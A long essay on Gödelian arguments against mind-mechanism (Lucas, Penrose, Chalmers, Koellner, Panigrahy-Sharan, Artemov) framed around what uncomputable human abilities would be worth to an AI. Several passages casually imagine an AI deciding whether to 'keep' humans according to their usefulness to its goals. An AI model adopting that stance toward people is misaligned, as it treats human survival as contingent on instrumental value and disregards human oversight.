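Penrose also argues that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, because it would have to handle questions beyond the reach of standard set theory, and these made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks it more plausible that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which happens to be non-computable. But if a general ability can produce advanced mathematics as a by-product, a computable one could too. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) writes that today's language models can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people, and that they acquired this ability from the same training that taught them to discuss Pokémon.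 This undermines the assumption that an algorithm good at abstract mathematics must have been selected for it, though it doesn't show how the brain evolved.

Finally, Penrose considers building robot mathematicians. Even if a finished robot's program were too complicated to understand, its designers would know the learning procedures that produced it. He argues that they could use these procedures to construct a formal system that generates everything such robots would ever firmly assert. The construction is mechanical, but somebody must still know that the system is sound. To supply that knowledge, Penrose turns to the robot's knowledge of itself, the basis of his new argument.

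### Supposing that I am F

Penrose presents the new argument in the book partly as a dialogue between a robot mathematician and its creator, Albert Imperator. At the end, the robot concludes that God must have inserted its algorithm through the chance elements in its construction, and it goes mad. Most reviewers missed the argument. Chalmers was the only one of the nine critics to discuss it in detail, and Penrose adopted his summary with one change.

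Let "I am F" be short for "the formal system F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that humans could in principle use". A mathematician shown F reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods prove only truths, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. Adding a true statement to a sound system gives a sound system, so F′ is sound as well.
4. Therefore G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
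5. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ contains both, so F′ should be able to prove G(F′).
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for every other formal system.

Lucas had tried something similar in *Satan stultified*, but a program could have drawn his conclusion from the same supposition. Penrose avoids this objection by comparing himself with F′, a system that already contains the supposition "I am F", and argues that he can still go beyond it.

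The mathematician also does not need to inspect F, however complicated it is, because its soundness follows from the mathematician's own soundness and the supposition that the mathematician and F are the same. Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws in Lucas's and Penrose's earlier work, and he saw no decisive refutation.

Chalmers starts from the supposition "I know that I am F", so he can conclude only that nobody can know which formal system they are. He thought even this would threaten AI, since it would mean that we could never discover by studying the brain that we were some system F. Penrose changes only the supposition, to "I am F". If the argument works in that form, it shows that we are not F, whether or not anyone could have discovered that we were.

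McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, points out that Penrose's proof is indirect. It derives a contradiction from the assumption that some program matches us, without identifying any task that people can do and computers cannot. If an AI deciding whether to keep humans accepted the proof, it would believe that they had an ability it lacked, but it would not know what to ask them.

### Why nobody can be certain of their own soundness

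Chalmers came to think that the problem is in step 2, where the mathematician relies on being sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he shows that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines.

Take a reasoner who knows ordinary arithmetic. "Believes" here means believes with the certainty of a proof. Chalmers assumes four things:

- Whenever the reasoner can prove a statement, it can also prove that it believes that statement.
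- It knows that if it believes A and believes "if A, then B", it also believes B.
- It knows that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- It is certain that it never believes a contradiction.

Gödel's technique yields a sentence J that is equivalent to "I do not believe J".

1. Suppose that the reasoner believed J. It knows what J is equivalent to, so it would believe that it does not believe J.
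2. It would also believe that it does believe J, so it would believe a contradiction.
3. The reasoner can follow these two steps itself. It therefore knows that if it believes J, it believes a contradiction.
4. It is certain that it never believes a contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe J. But that is equivalent to J, so it now believes J.
5. By steps 1 and 2, it believes a contradiction.

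Benacerraf's sentence K had led to a similar problem, but he assumed the stronger principle that whatever he can prove is true. The argument here requires only that the reasoner be certain of its own consistency. Chalmers concludes that Penrose rejects the wrong assumption when the new argument reaches its contradiction. Penrose gives up "I am F", but certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without that assumption. We cannot be unassailably certain that we are sound, though we may well be.

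McCullough illustrates this with a thought experiment. Scientists connect a person's brain to two lights. The "yes" light flashes if she believes the answer to a question is yes, and the "no" light flashes if she believes it is no. They ask her, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If she believes it will, only the "yes" light flashes, and she is wrong. If she believes it won't, the "no" light flashes, and she is wrong again. Suppose she is certain that her beliefs are always true. She can then infer that she will never settle on either answer, so the "no" light will stay dark. But then she believes the answer is no, so the light flashes. Thinking harder would not help her, whether or not her brain is a computer.

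McCullough also shows that Gödel's result extends to some systems that no program can produce. One example is ZFC with every true statement of arithmetic added as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, and anyone who could consult them would have a halting oracle and much more, but the system still cannot prove its own consistency. McCullough argues that if reasoning like Penrose's ruled out computational theories of the mind, it would rule out every other mathematical theory of the mind too. That would be awkward for Penrose, who hopes for a scientific theory of the mind based on new physics.

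### Penrose's restriction to halting questions

Penrose replied in 1996 that Chalmers and McCullough let their reasoner hold beliefs about too many kinds of statement. Mathematicians avoid similar paradoxes about sets by not reasoning about the set of all sets. He proposed considering only Π1 statements, which are claims that a given program never halts.

He imagines a reasoner that asserts all true Π1 statements and nothing else. It can privately reflect that all its assertions are true without contradiction. A contradiction would require a Π1 version of J, the statement "I do not assert J." If a program produced the reasoner's assertions, J would be a Π1 statement, because we could search the program's output for J and stop if we found it. But no program produces them, so the reasoner is not allowed to assert J.

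This answers part of the criticism. A reasoner can trust itself without contradiction if its assertions are limited in the right way, and it then matters whether the reasoner is a program. But Penrose says himself that his example is a halting oracle, so it shows that such an oracle could consistently trust itself and leaves open whether people are anything like one.

The restriction is also hard to maintain in the new argument. Steps 4 and 5 depend on a judgement of the form "if I am F, then this program never halts". This judgement is not a Π1 statement, although its second half is, because "I am F" is about what humans can prove. The mathematician must therefore be certain that judgements like this are sound as well. A sound program could not have that certainty, for the reason Penrose gives, and a mechanist can deny that people are entitled to it.

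Suppose a program were built to be certain of its own soundness in this way. If we showed it its own code and asked whether it is that program, it would go through Penrose's six steps and wrongly conclude that it is not. A person who finds the six steps convincing could be making the same mistake, so the fact that they convince people is not evidence that people are not programs.

Penrose thinks mathematicians are unlikely to distrust their own methods, since the point of a proof is to produce belief. This is partly right, because nobody relies on a method of proof they think is unreliable. But the new argument requires a mathematician to have a proof that every argument she could ever accept is correct, and she can trust every proof she has checked without having one.

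### Attempts to state the argument exactly

Feferman noticed that Penrose used "sound" in two senses, sometimes meaning that a system proves only true Π1 statements and sometimes that everything it proves is true. He also listed several technical errors, including Penrose's claim that adding its Gödel sentence to a consistent system always leaves it consistent. For a counterexample, let F be Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. F is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem, and its Gödel sentence is true and equivalent to the statement that F is consistent. But if F is consistent, then so is PA, which contradicts F's extra axiom. Adding this true sentence to F therefore makes F inconsistent.

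Penrose accepted the corrections and changed later printings of the book. Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves undermine the case for Penrose's conclusion. He was more critical of Penrose's view that we come to trust a system by understanding what its axioms are about and seeing that they are true. Proof theorists can often show instead that a strong system is consistent if a weaker, less doubtful one is. Feferman thought all the mathematics used in science could probably be done in a system that reduces to PA in this way.

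In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) tests the simpler argument by writing its assumptions as axioms. His system, called EAT, describes what an idealised human mind can prove, using assumptions that are generous to Penrose. The mind knows every truth of pure logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It draws every consequence of what it knows, everything it knows is true, and it knows that it has these abilities and is always right. Koellner avoids the contradiction that Chalmers found by limiting the language so that it cannot express a sentence like J.

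EAT proves Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use a knowably sound algorithm. But William Reinhardt proved that EAT is consistent with the claim that some Turing machine produces exactly the statements the idealised mind can prove. Timothy Carlson later proved that the mind could know that it is a machine, although it cannot know which one. So no argument that uses only the assumptions in EAT can refute mechanism.

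To go further, Penrose would need a way of knowing whether any proposed system is consistent. Koellner gives the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew whether it was true when Koellner wrote.

EAT cannot express the new argument, which applies truth and provability to statements that are themselves about truth and provability. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if these concepts apply without restriction, as he seems to need. The usual restrictions either invalidate a step in his reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Per Lindström also published papers on the argument in 2001 and 2006. By then logicians commonly agreed that it was inconclusive, but the exact reason was less clear.

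Koellner took up that question in a sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018). He works in a system called DTK, in which statements about truth can refer to other statements about truth. To handle paradoxes, it separates determinate statements, which are definitely true or false, from the rest. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, and the system can neither prove nor refute mechanism. Strengthening its principles about what the mind can prove does not change these results, and Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to its theory of truth would either.

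*Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends two steps in Penrose's argument that Koellner had rejected because they apply rules to statements that are not determinate. The paper argues that both steps become legitimate if we take the statements to be about arithmetical formulas only, although it still finds the argument partly inconclusive. According to a later paper, *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, the restricted version proves that, under certain conditions, the mathematics humans can know differs from what any formal system can prove.

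Even if those conditions held, humans would be useful to an AI only if they knew something that its own programs would miss. Differing from every formal system would not be enough. Suppose that people could know only some of the theorems of ZFC, and that no program could list exactly those theorems. Their knowledge would not match the output of any formal system, but a program that listed all the theorems of ZFC would eventually print everything they knew.

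Stern, in *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, reaches a more negative result: no consistent theory can express the new argument in a straightforward way. He finds a reasonable theory of truth and provability in which Penrose's general strategy leads to a sound argument against mechanism, but the argument works only because of a feature he calls pathological, so he considers it implausible.

### Where opinion stands

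Feferman rejected Penrose's arguments without accepting mechanism. He found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose had done nothing to strengthen that conviction. His own reasons came from how mathematicians work. A program based on a formal system could generate every proof in order until it reached the required one, but he thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians do anything similar. They combine insight, inspiration and rough reasoning, and produce a checkable proof only at the end. He agreed with Penrose that machines could not share this understanding.

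Feferman's contrast between people and programs was reasonable for the theorem-proving programs of 1995. It no longer holds, because the AI systems that now solve open problems do not go through every proof in order either. In any case, mechanism requires only that some program could produce the same results, by any method.

The logician Martin Davis was a mechanist, but he did not think Gödel's theorem supported his side. De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025), in *Martin Davis*, quote him as saying that there is room for disagreement about whether people develop mathematics by following algorithms, but that the theorem "has nothing decisive to contribute" to the question. Penrose continued to disagree, and Koellner reports that he defended the new argument at a 2006 conference for Gödel's centenary and in the version he published in 2011.

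Aaronson wrote in September 2026 that Penrose was wrong to claim that AI could never work, and that most experts agree Penrose was wrong. He added that AI systems now outperform most humans at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge. This performance counts heavily against Penrose's expectation that computers would fall short of ordinary human understanding without some non-computable ingredient. It does not refute the claim that an ideal mathematician could settle some question that no program can, since nobody has tested an ideal mathematician.

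Aaronson leaves the question of consciousness open. He writes that, for all we know, "even Penrose could be right" that consciousness has something to do with exotic physics that brains can use and digital computers cannot. In that case, a computer might have no experiences and still be able to answer every question that a person can.

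## What incompleteness does show about humans and machines

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas or Penrose did. In a lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that humans could never solve by proof. Logicians call this Gödel's disjunction. Koellner reports that Gödel considered it a "mathematically established fact" and allowed that both halves could be true.

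The "mind" here is an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and memory who proves only truths. Suppose some program lists exactly the statements she can prove. The program corresponds to a sound formal system F, so there is a true sentence that F cannot prove. F cannot prove the sentence's negation either, because the negation is false. The mathematician can prove only what F proves, so if a machine proves exactly what she can, there is a problem she can never settle. The problem can even be whether a particular polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

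The same argument applies to any sound reasoner, human or not. An AI that is a program cannot surpass every program, so if it is sound, there are problems it can never solve. It could work this out for itself, but it would not learn from this whether anyone else could solve them.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine. Koellner says he also believed that no mathematical problem is beyond human reason, whereas Kossak (2020), in the preface to *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, says he thought both halves of the disjunction were true, which would put some problems beyond human reason. The difference matters because if no problem is beyond an idealised human, she could answer every halting question and many harder ones. This is the boldest form of the hope that humans have something to offer an AI. But Gödel did not claim to have proved either half. He told Hao Wang that a clear proof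 that the mind is not a machine would follow once somebody resolved the paradoxes about concepts, such as truth, that can apply to themselves.

Gödel's theorems don't settle which half is true. Like Penrose's simpler argument, they show only that no program a person knows to be sound can match her mathematics, so a program she doesn't know to be sound might still match it. Gödel remarked that a mind in that position might mistake its inability to understand itself for a lack of limits. Benacerraf later raised the same possibility against Lucas.

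### Machines that know they are machines

The theorems of Reinhardt and Carlson make this possibility precise. An idealised mind that knows it is always right could be a program, and could even know that it is one, but it could not know which program it is. Similarly, someone can know that one ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which one.

Suppose the mind knew that it was the program with system F. It knows that everything it proves is true, so it would know that F is sound and therefore consistent. It could then prove Con(F), which F cannot prove. If the mind knows only that it is some program, it still knows that it will never prove 0 = 1, but it cannot turn this into the arithmetical sentence Con(F) because it does not know what F is.

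An AI might be able to read its own code, so a different trade-off is more relevant to it. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a program that knows exactly which program it is. Everything the program knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true. So a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, or know exactly which machine it is, but not both. The reasoners in all these results may be programs, so neither kind of self-knowledge is a sign that a reasoner is more than a machine.

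### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

A recent theorem seems to give humans a more definite advantage. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that either answer a question or abstain, for example by outputting "don't know". They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
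- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs, on tests or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at the same time.

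The main example is program verification. The system, A, receives the text of a program and has to say whether the program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. Suppose for now that A always finishes and does not use randomness. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program called Gödel_program, which takes no input and works as follows:

1. Run A on the text of Gödel_program.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
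3. If A outputs anything else, halt.

If A output "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so the program halts, which means it is well-behaved. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot give the correct answer. The proof of Turing's theorem about the halting problem uses a similar construction.

A more elaborate version does not assume that A always finishes or that it is deterministic. This Gödel_program takes two inputs, a program P and what is supposed to be a step-by-step record T of A running on P. If the record is genuine and ends with A outputting "well-behaved", Gödel_program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns P's output with "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0.

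If A is accurate, this program always halts. Checking a record takes a finite time, and the program runs P only if A has declared P well-behaved, in which case P halts. Suppose some possible run of A declared Gödel_program well-behaved. Given its own text and the record of that run, Gödel_program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. An accurate A therefore has no chance of giving the right answer, even if it chooses its answers at random.

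Panigrahy and Sharan use a similar argument to extend the result to planning problems, and to checking whether a program ever enters a state that its users have defined as harmful, provided that A always finishes and does not enter such states itself.

Letting A give probabilities doesn't help either, even if they only have to be within 0.25 of the truth. Another program can run A many times on the program's own text to estimate how often A outputs "halts". If the estimate is more than half the time, the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts. Any nonzero chance of A outputting "halts" is too far from the truth, so A can stay calibrated only by always abstaining, in which case the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

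### A proof that saves a trillion steps

The halting problem has no time limit, but practical questions often do. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore prove a version in which A has to say whether a program halts within T steps. For each T, they construct this program:

1. Ask A whether this program halts within T steps.
2. If A outputs "does not halt within T steps", halt.
3. If A outputs anything else, loop forever.

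Suppose again that A is always right. The program can halt only after A has output that it does not halt within T steps. Halting within T steps would make that output false, so the program does not halt within T steps. This proof is equally short whether T is a thousand or a trillion.

A cannot reach the same answer quickly. Besides running A, the program takes only a small fixed number of steps, c. If A gave the correct answer in fewer than T − c steps, the program would halt before the limit, and the answer would be wrong. So if A stops that early, it must output "don't know". When T is a trillion, someone who trusts A can learn from a few lines of reasoning what A needs almost a trillion steps to establish.

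If A may run for slightly longer than T steps, it can give the right answer, because the program waiting for that answer will then halt too late to make A wrong. So A lacks a shortcut here, rather than an ability that no program could have.

### What the human contributes

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem concerns systems that are accurate and that people assume to be accurate. They do not present it as a new version of Penrose's argument, and they say they do not aim to separate human reasoning from AI in general or to argue that human reasoning is strictly superior.

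The apparent human advantage comes mostly from assuming that A is accurate. A could prove the statement "if A is accurate, then Gödel_program is well-behaved", since the argument is elementary. People who trust A then add the premise that A is accurate. Putnam found the same gap in Lucas's argument, which needed the added premise that the machine was consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan fill the gap by defining a human solution to include proofs that rely on trust. If that trust is misplaced, such a solution can be false.

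The definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding. A system fails it by missing a single problem, and a person can fail it the same way. Lucas cannot consistently assert Whiteley's sentence about him, while everyone else can, but nobody would conclude that his mind works on different principles from theirs.

### Replacing the human with a second program

We can test whether the advantage belongs to humans by replacing the human with another program. Let B be a program that can carry out elementary proofs and assumes, as the people who trust A do, that A is accurate. B can reproduce their proof line by line and will conclude that Gödel_program is well-behaved. It can also produce the short proof in the time-bounded case.

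B could be a copy of A with the added premise "A is accurate", so it need not be more intelligent than A. An unaltered copy could not serve as B, because it would give the same answers as A. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the enlarged system has its own Gödel_program, which it cannot certify. But a third program could certify that Gödel_program, just as a human could.

For the simple version of Gödel_program, B does not need to trust A. It can run Gödel_program, wait while A outputs "don't know", and watch the program halt. A cannot do this, because running Gödel_program involves running A on the same question again, so B does need to be a different program from A. Trust becomes necessary in the version that takes inputs, because there are infinitely many inputs to check. In the time-bounded version, trust saves B from running the program for T steps.

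An AI might well have a use for such a checker, but another AI can do the checking. For example, an AI might write software that calls on that same AI, and then need a guarantee about what the software will do. Panigrahy and Sharan consider such calls plausible for general-purpose systems.

Humans could judge whether A is accurate by reading its code, testing it on problems with known answers and looking at its record, but a program could do all of these things too. To be better placed than any program, humans would need a way of recognising accurate systems that no program could imitate, which is the unusual ability that Lucas needed. The theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan gives no reason to think that they have it, because the theorem assumes trust and does not explain how people came by it.

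Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, constructs an infinite sequence of formal systems whose statements are all true. Each system includes the exact code of all the others and the claim that everything the earlier ones prove is true. A program can therefore have full information about another program's code and also accept all its results as true, but it cannot do both for itself.

Trust of this kind cannot be mutual. Suppose that two systems, A and B, could each prove the other consistent. A could then prove its own consistency. If A were inconsistent, there would be a finite proof of a contradiction in A, which B could verify. B would then prove A both consistent and inconsistent, so B would be inconsistent too. But A can prove that B is consistent, so it can conclude that A is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.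 Two consistent programs therefore cannot prove each other consistent, and neither can a longer circle of programs in which each proves the next consistent.

So in any arrangement of checkers, at least one has no other checker to prove it reliable. A human could be that checker, but her reliability would be just as unproved as a program's.

### Confidence without proof

An AI may not need a proof of its own consistency. The contradictions that Chalmers and McCullough found arise when a reasoner is certain of its own reliability, but a program can have high credence in its reliability without being certain.

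Scott Garrabrant and colleagues worked out a detailed theory of such credences in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement eventually pays one dollar if the statement is provable and nothing if its negation is. Every day a program sets a price for each share. The price is the program's credence, so 80 cents means a probability of 80%. The program also receives a growing list of theorems from a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA).

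On this account, the prices are reasonable if no trader who follows an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can set prices that meet this condition. The program is far too slow to use, but its existence shows that reasonable prices don't require anything non-computable.

Such a program becomes confident that PA is free of short contradictions, even when "short" covers far more proofs than the program has had time to check. For day n, take the statement that no proof of a contradiction in PA has fewer than 2^(2^n) symbols. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these statements, because each needs only a finite search. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for PA to prove the statement, and collect a dollar. The program has to prevent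 unlimited profits, so its price on day n for that day's statement must approach one dollar as n grows. The same holds if any other computable function replaces 2^(2^n), however fast it grows.

By contrast, the program never becomes certain of Con(PA), the statement that there is no contradiction of any length. Its credence in Con(PA) settles at some value above 0 and below 1. The theory allows that value to be high but does not guarantee it.

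A program with credences can also handle sentences like Chalmers's J, which was equivalent to "I do not believe J". Consider the sentence "the program's credence in this sentence today is below 50%". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying. If the price were clearly above 50 cents, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling. Over time, the program's credence in sentences of this type approaches 50%, without contradiction.

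Human confidence in PA is not obviously different. People understand the axioms, find them convincing, and have found no contradiction. They can therefore be very sure that PA is consistent without having ruled out every possible error in their own reasoning.

### A consistency proof inside Peano arithmetic

In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency, and that this undercuts the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. He accepts Gödel's second theorem, which shows that PA cannot prove the sentence Con(PA), but he disputes that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency.

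Con(PA) is a single sentence about all numbers. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of sentences: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. Logicians already knew that PA can prove each sentence in the series, since checking one number is mechanical. But this leaves open whether PA can prove that it can prove every sentence in the series.

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, supplied what he calls a selector proof, which has two parts. The first is a program that takes a number n and constructs a PA-proof of the nth sentence in the series. The second is a single proof in PA that the program does this for every n.

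The program uses a familiar argument for the consistency of PA: the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot carry out this argument for all proofs at once, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for every sentence of arithmetic. But PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. The program finds the most complex formula in a given proof and chooses a definition of truth that covers that level. It then shows that every line of the proof is true by that definition. Since 0 = 1 is not, the proof cannot end in 0 = 1.

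Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because the program uses more of PA's axioms as the proofs it examines become more complex. PA has infinitely many axioms, and no finite subset is enough for all the proofs the program constructs. If PA could prove that some finite subset was enough for all of them, the selector proof would yield an ordinary proof of Con(PA) in PA.

Artemov also argues that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the consistency of PA. The axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers, and also of larger structures that contain extra, "infinite" numbers. In some of these structures, an infinite number behaves as if it coded a proof of 0 = 1. Real proofs are finite, so this number does not code one, but it still makes Con(PA) false in that structure.

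A critic can answer that the axioms of PA are meant to describe the ordinary whole numbers, and that on this reading Con(PA) means exactly that PA has no proof of a contradiction. Artemov's program produces, for every n, a PA-proof that n does not code a contradiction. Concluding that no number codes one requires assuming that what PA proves is true, which PA cannot prove in general. Artemov replies that PA can prove this step for each particular number, and that the series consists only of these particular cases.

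The dispute began years before the 2026 paper. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, recalled that Michael Detlefsen had long ago argued for a similar conclusion without convincing him. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised a sharper objection on the same list. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck considered the claim that, for every n, a system proves that n does not code a contradiction. A weak theory of arithmetic can prove this about every system that contains basic arithmetic, including PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom, because a consistent system can prove each required sentence by checking the number, and an inconsistent system proves every sentence.

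Artemov replied that he had not proposed this and that his paper had mentioned the notion only to reject it, but Heck was not satisfied. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a selector can use the same trick by testing whether n codes a contradiction and, if so, using the contradiction to prove that n does not. Artemov excludes such selectors by requiring that the proof also be a genuine argument for consistency when read informally. His method therefore depends centrally on an informal judgement. He points out that the usual view needs one too, because PA can prove some artificial statements of consistency, which logicians reject as not having the right meaning.

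Artemov reports that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA cannot give a selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any stronger system. But PA can give one for some systems stronger than PA, and *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) finds infinitely many of them.

Even if Artemov is right about what consistency means, Lucas can still ask for a proof of the sentence Con(PA). Artemov proves that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so PA still cannot prove that sentence, although ZFC can.

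## What an uncomputable ability would be worth to an AI

Suppose Lucas and Penrose are right, and people can answer some family of questions that no program can. How much an AI would gain from this ability depends on the family. If people could tell whether any given program eventually halts, they would be worth a great deal to an AI. But Lucas and Penrose point only to people's ability to see that Gödel sentences are true, and an AI would have little use for that.

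### A person who could answer every halting question

A woman who could correctly tell whether any program halts could settle any Π1 statement, including Goldbach's conjecture. This leaves aside how an AI could check her answers.

She could also tell the AI which mathematical statements have proofs. For any statement, the AI can write a program that searches ZFC for a proof and stops if it finds one. This helps even with statements that are not Π1, such as the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. No single number could refute that conjecture, but a search might find a proof of it. If a proof exists, the AI could ask her about shorter and shorter proofs, then about proofs that begin with particular symbols, and use her answers to work out the proof one symbol at a time.

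The same method works on searches that are finite but far too long to run. A common type of encryption uses a key of 256 binary digits, so there are about 10^77 possible keys. The AI could write a program that tries every key beginning with 0, halts if one of them turns an intercepted message into readable text, and otherwise loops forever. Her answer about whether the program halts would reveal the first digit, and 255 more questions would reveal the rest. Even if each question took her an afternoon, the AI would have the key within a year.

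She could also help with prediction. Aaronson writes that the old ideas about intelligence that proved right link it to prediction, and prediction to compression. The ideal compression of some data is the shortest program that outputs it, and the length of that program is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. No program can always find this shortest program, because some candidates run forever and no program can reliably tell which. With her help, the AI could discard those, run the rest from shortest to longest, and stop at the first one that output the data. But current AI systems already manage very well with approximations.

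She could not tell the AI how heavy a particle is or whether a drug works unless the AI already had a program that accurately simulated the relevant physics or chemistry. She would also give no reasons for her answers. Even so, an AI with almost any goal would want to keep her. Neither Lucas nor Penrose claims that any living person can do what she does.

### One question about the Riemann hypothesis

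Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2002, Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent statement that can be stated using only school mathematics.

For a whole number n, let σ(n) be the sum of the numbers that divide it, and let H_n be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every whole number n from 1 upwards satisfies

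σ(n) ≤ H_n + e^(H_n) × ln(H_n),

where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H_12 is about 3.103, and the right-hand side comes to about 28.32, so 12 passes narrowly.

The right-hand side is rarely a whole number, and a program can only approximate it. The following program therefore goes back over the same numbers repeatedly, with greater precision each time.

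1. Start with k = 2.
2. For every n from 2 to k, calculate the right-hand side to k decimal places.
3. If σ(n) is larger for some n, by more than rounding could explain, stop. Otherwise add 1 to k and go back to step 2.

If the Riemann hypothesis is false, some number breaks the inequality, and the program eventually finds one and halts. If it is true, the program runs forever. A halting oracle could therefore have settled the hypothesis with one question at any time since 1859, if anyone had known how to express it as a question about whether a program halts.

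The AI company Anthropic had to use a slower method. A staff member asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to try to settle the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that the attempt had failed, but that Claude had made progress on a related problem by proving that a larger share of the zeta function's zeros obey the hypothesis than anyone had shown before.

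The proof Levent Alpöge released in November is a 17-million-line library in the proof-checking language Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. There is no version for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

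Other people confirmed the proof within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors, and one independently written checker checked the whole proof in under half an hour. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several different checkers accept it.

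An oracle would have saved months of work here, but it would have supplied only the word "true". The proof also contains new methods, and Torres reports that number theorists are already discussing what else those methods might lead to. But the hypothesis might have been true but unprovable in ZFC, as some Π1 statements are, and then only something like an oracle could have helped. Nobody knows whether this is the case for any of the famous unsolved Π1 statements.

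Humans did contribute to this result. In a statement quoted by Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Alpöge wrote that he found the proof "working with Claude". Torres's round-up contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. An AI that still needed such guidance would have a reason to keep a few mathematicians. But the guidance is ordinary expertise, and the October results suggest that AI systems need less and less of it.

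### What Gödel sentences are worth

The ability that Lucas and Penrose describe is much narrower than an oracle's. Suppose an AI does its mathematics in ZFC, and a person assures it that G(ZFC) is true. The AI learns that one contrived sentence about ZFC has no proof in ZFC. The design of a bridge, a drug or a weapon is unlikely to depend on this. If Feferman was right that all the mathematics used in science fits into a system that reduces to Peano arithmetic (PA), ZFC is already far stronger than an engineer needs.

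Some unprovable statements are more natural. In his talks, Penrose uses one that R. L. Goodstein discovered in 1944. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, with any exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it goes 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time, but it reaches 0 after more than 10^121,000,000 steps. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this.

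People can know that Goodstein's theorem is true, although Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove it. But ZFC set theory can, and a program can check Goodstein's argument. An AI that had confined itself to PA would do better to adopt stronger axioms than to keep a human.

Adding a consistency statement to a system's axioms can make some proofs much shorter. If F is a system such as PA, then F with Con(F) as an extra axiom proves in a few lines that F has no proof of a contradiction shorter than 10^100 symbols. F alone can also prove this, but only with a proof far too long to write down. Gödel noted in 1936 that stronger systems can make proofs much shorter. An AI might want these shorter proofs, but writing down Con(F) and adding it to the axioms is a mechanical step. A program can also repeat this step through long progressions of systems, as Good observed in reply to Lucas.

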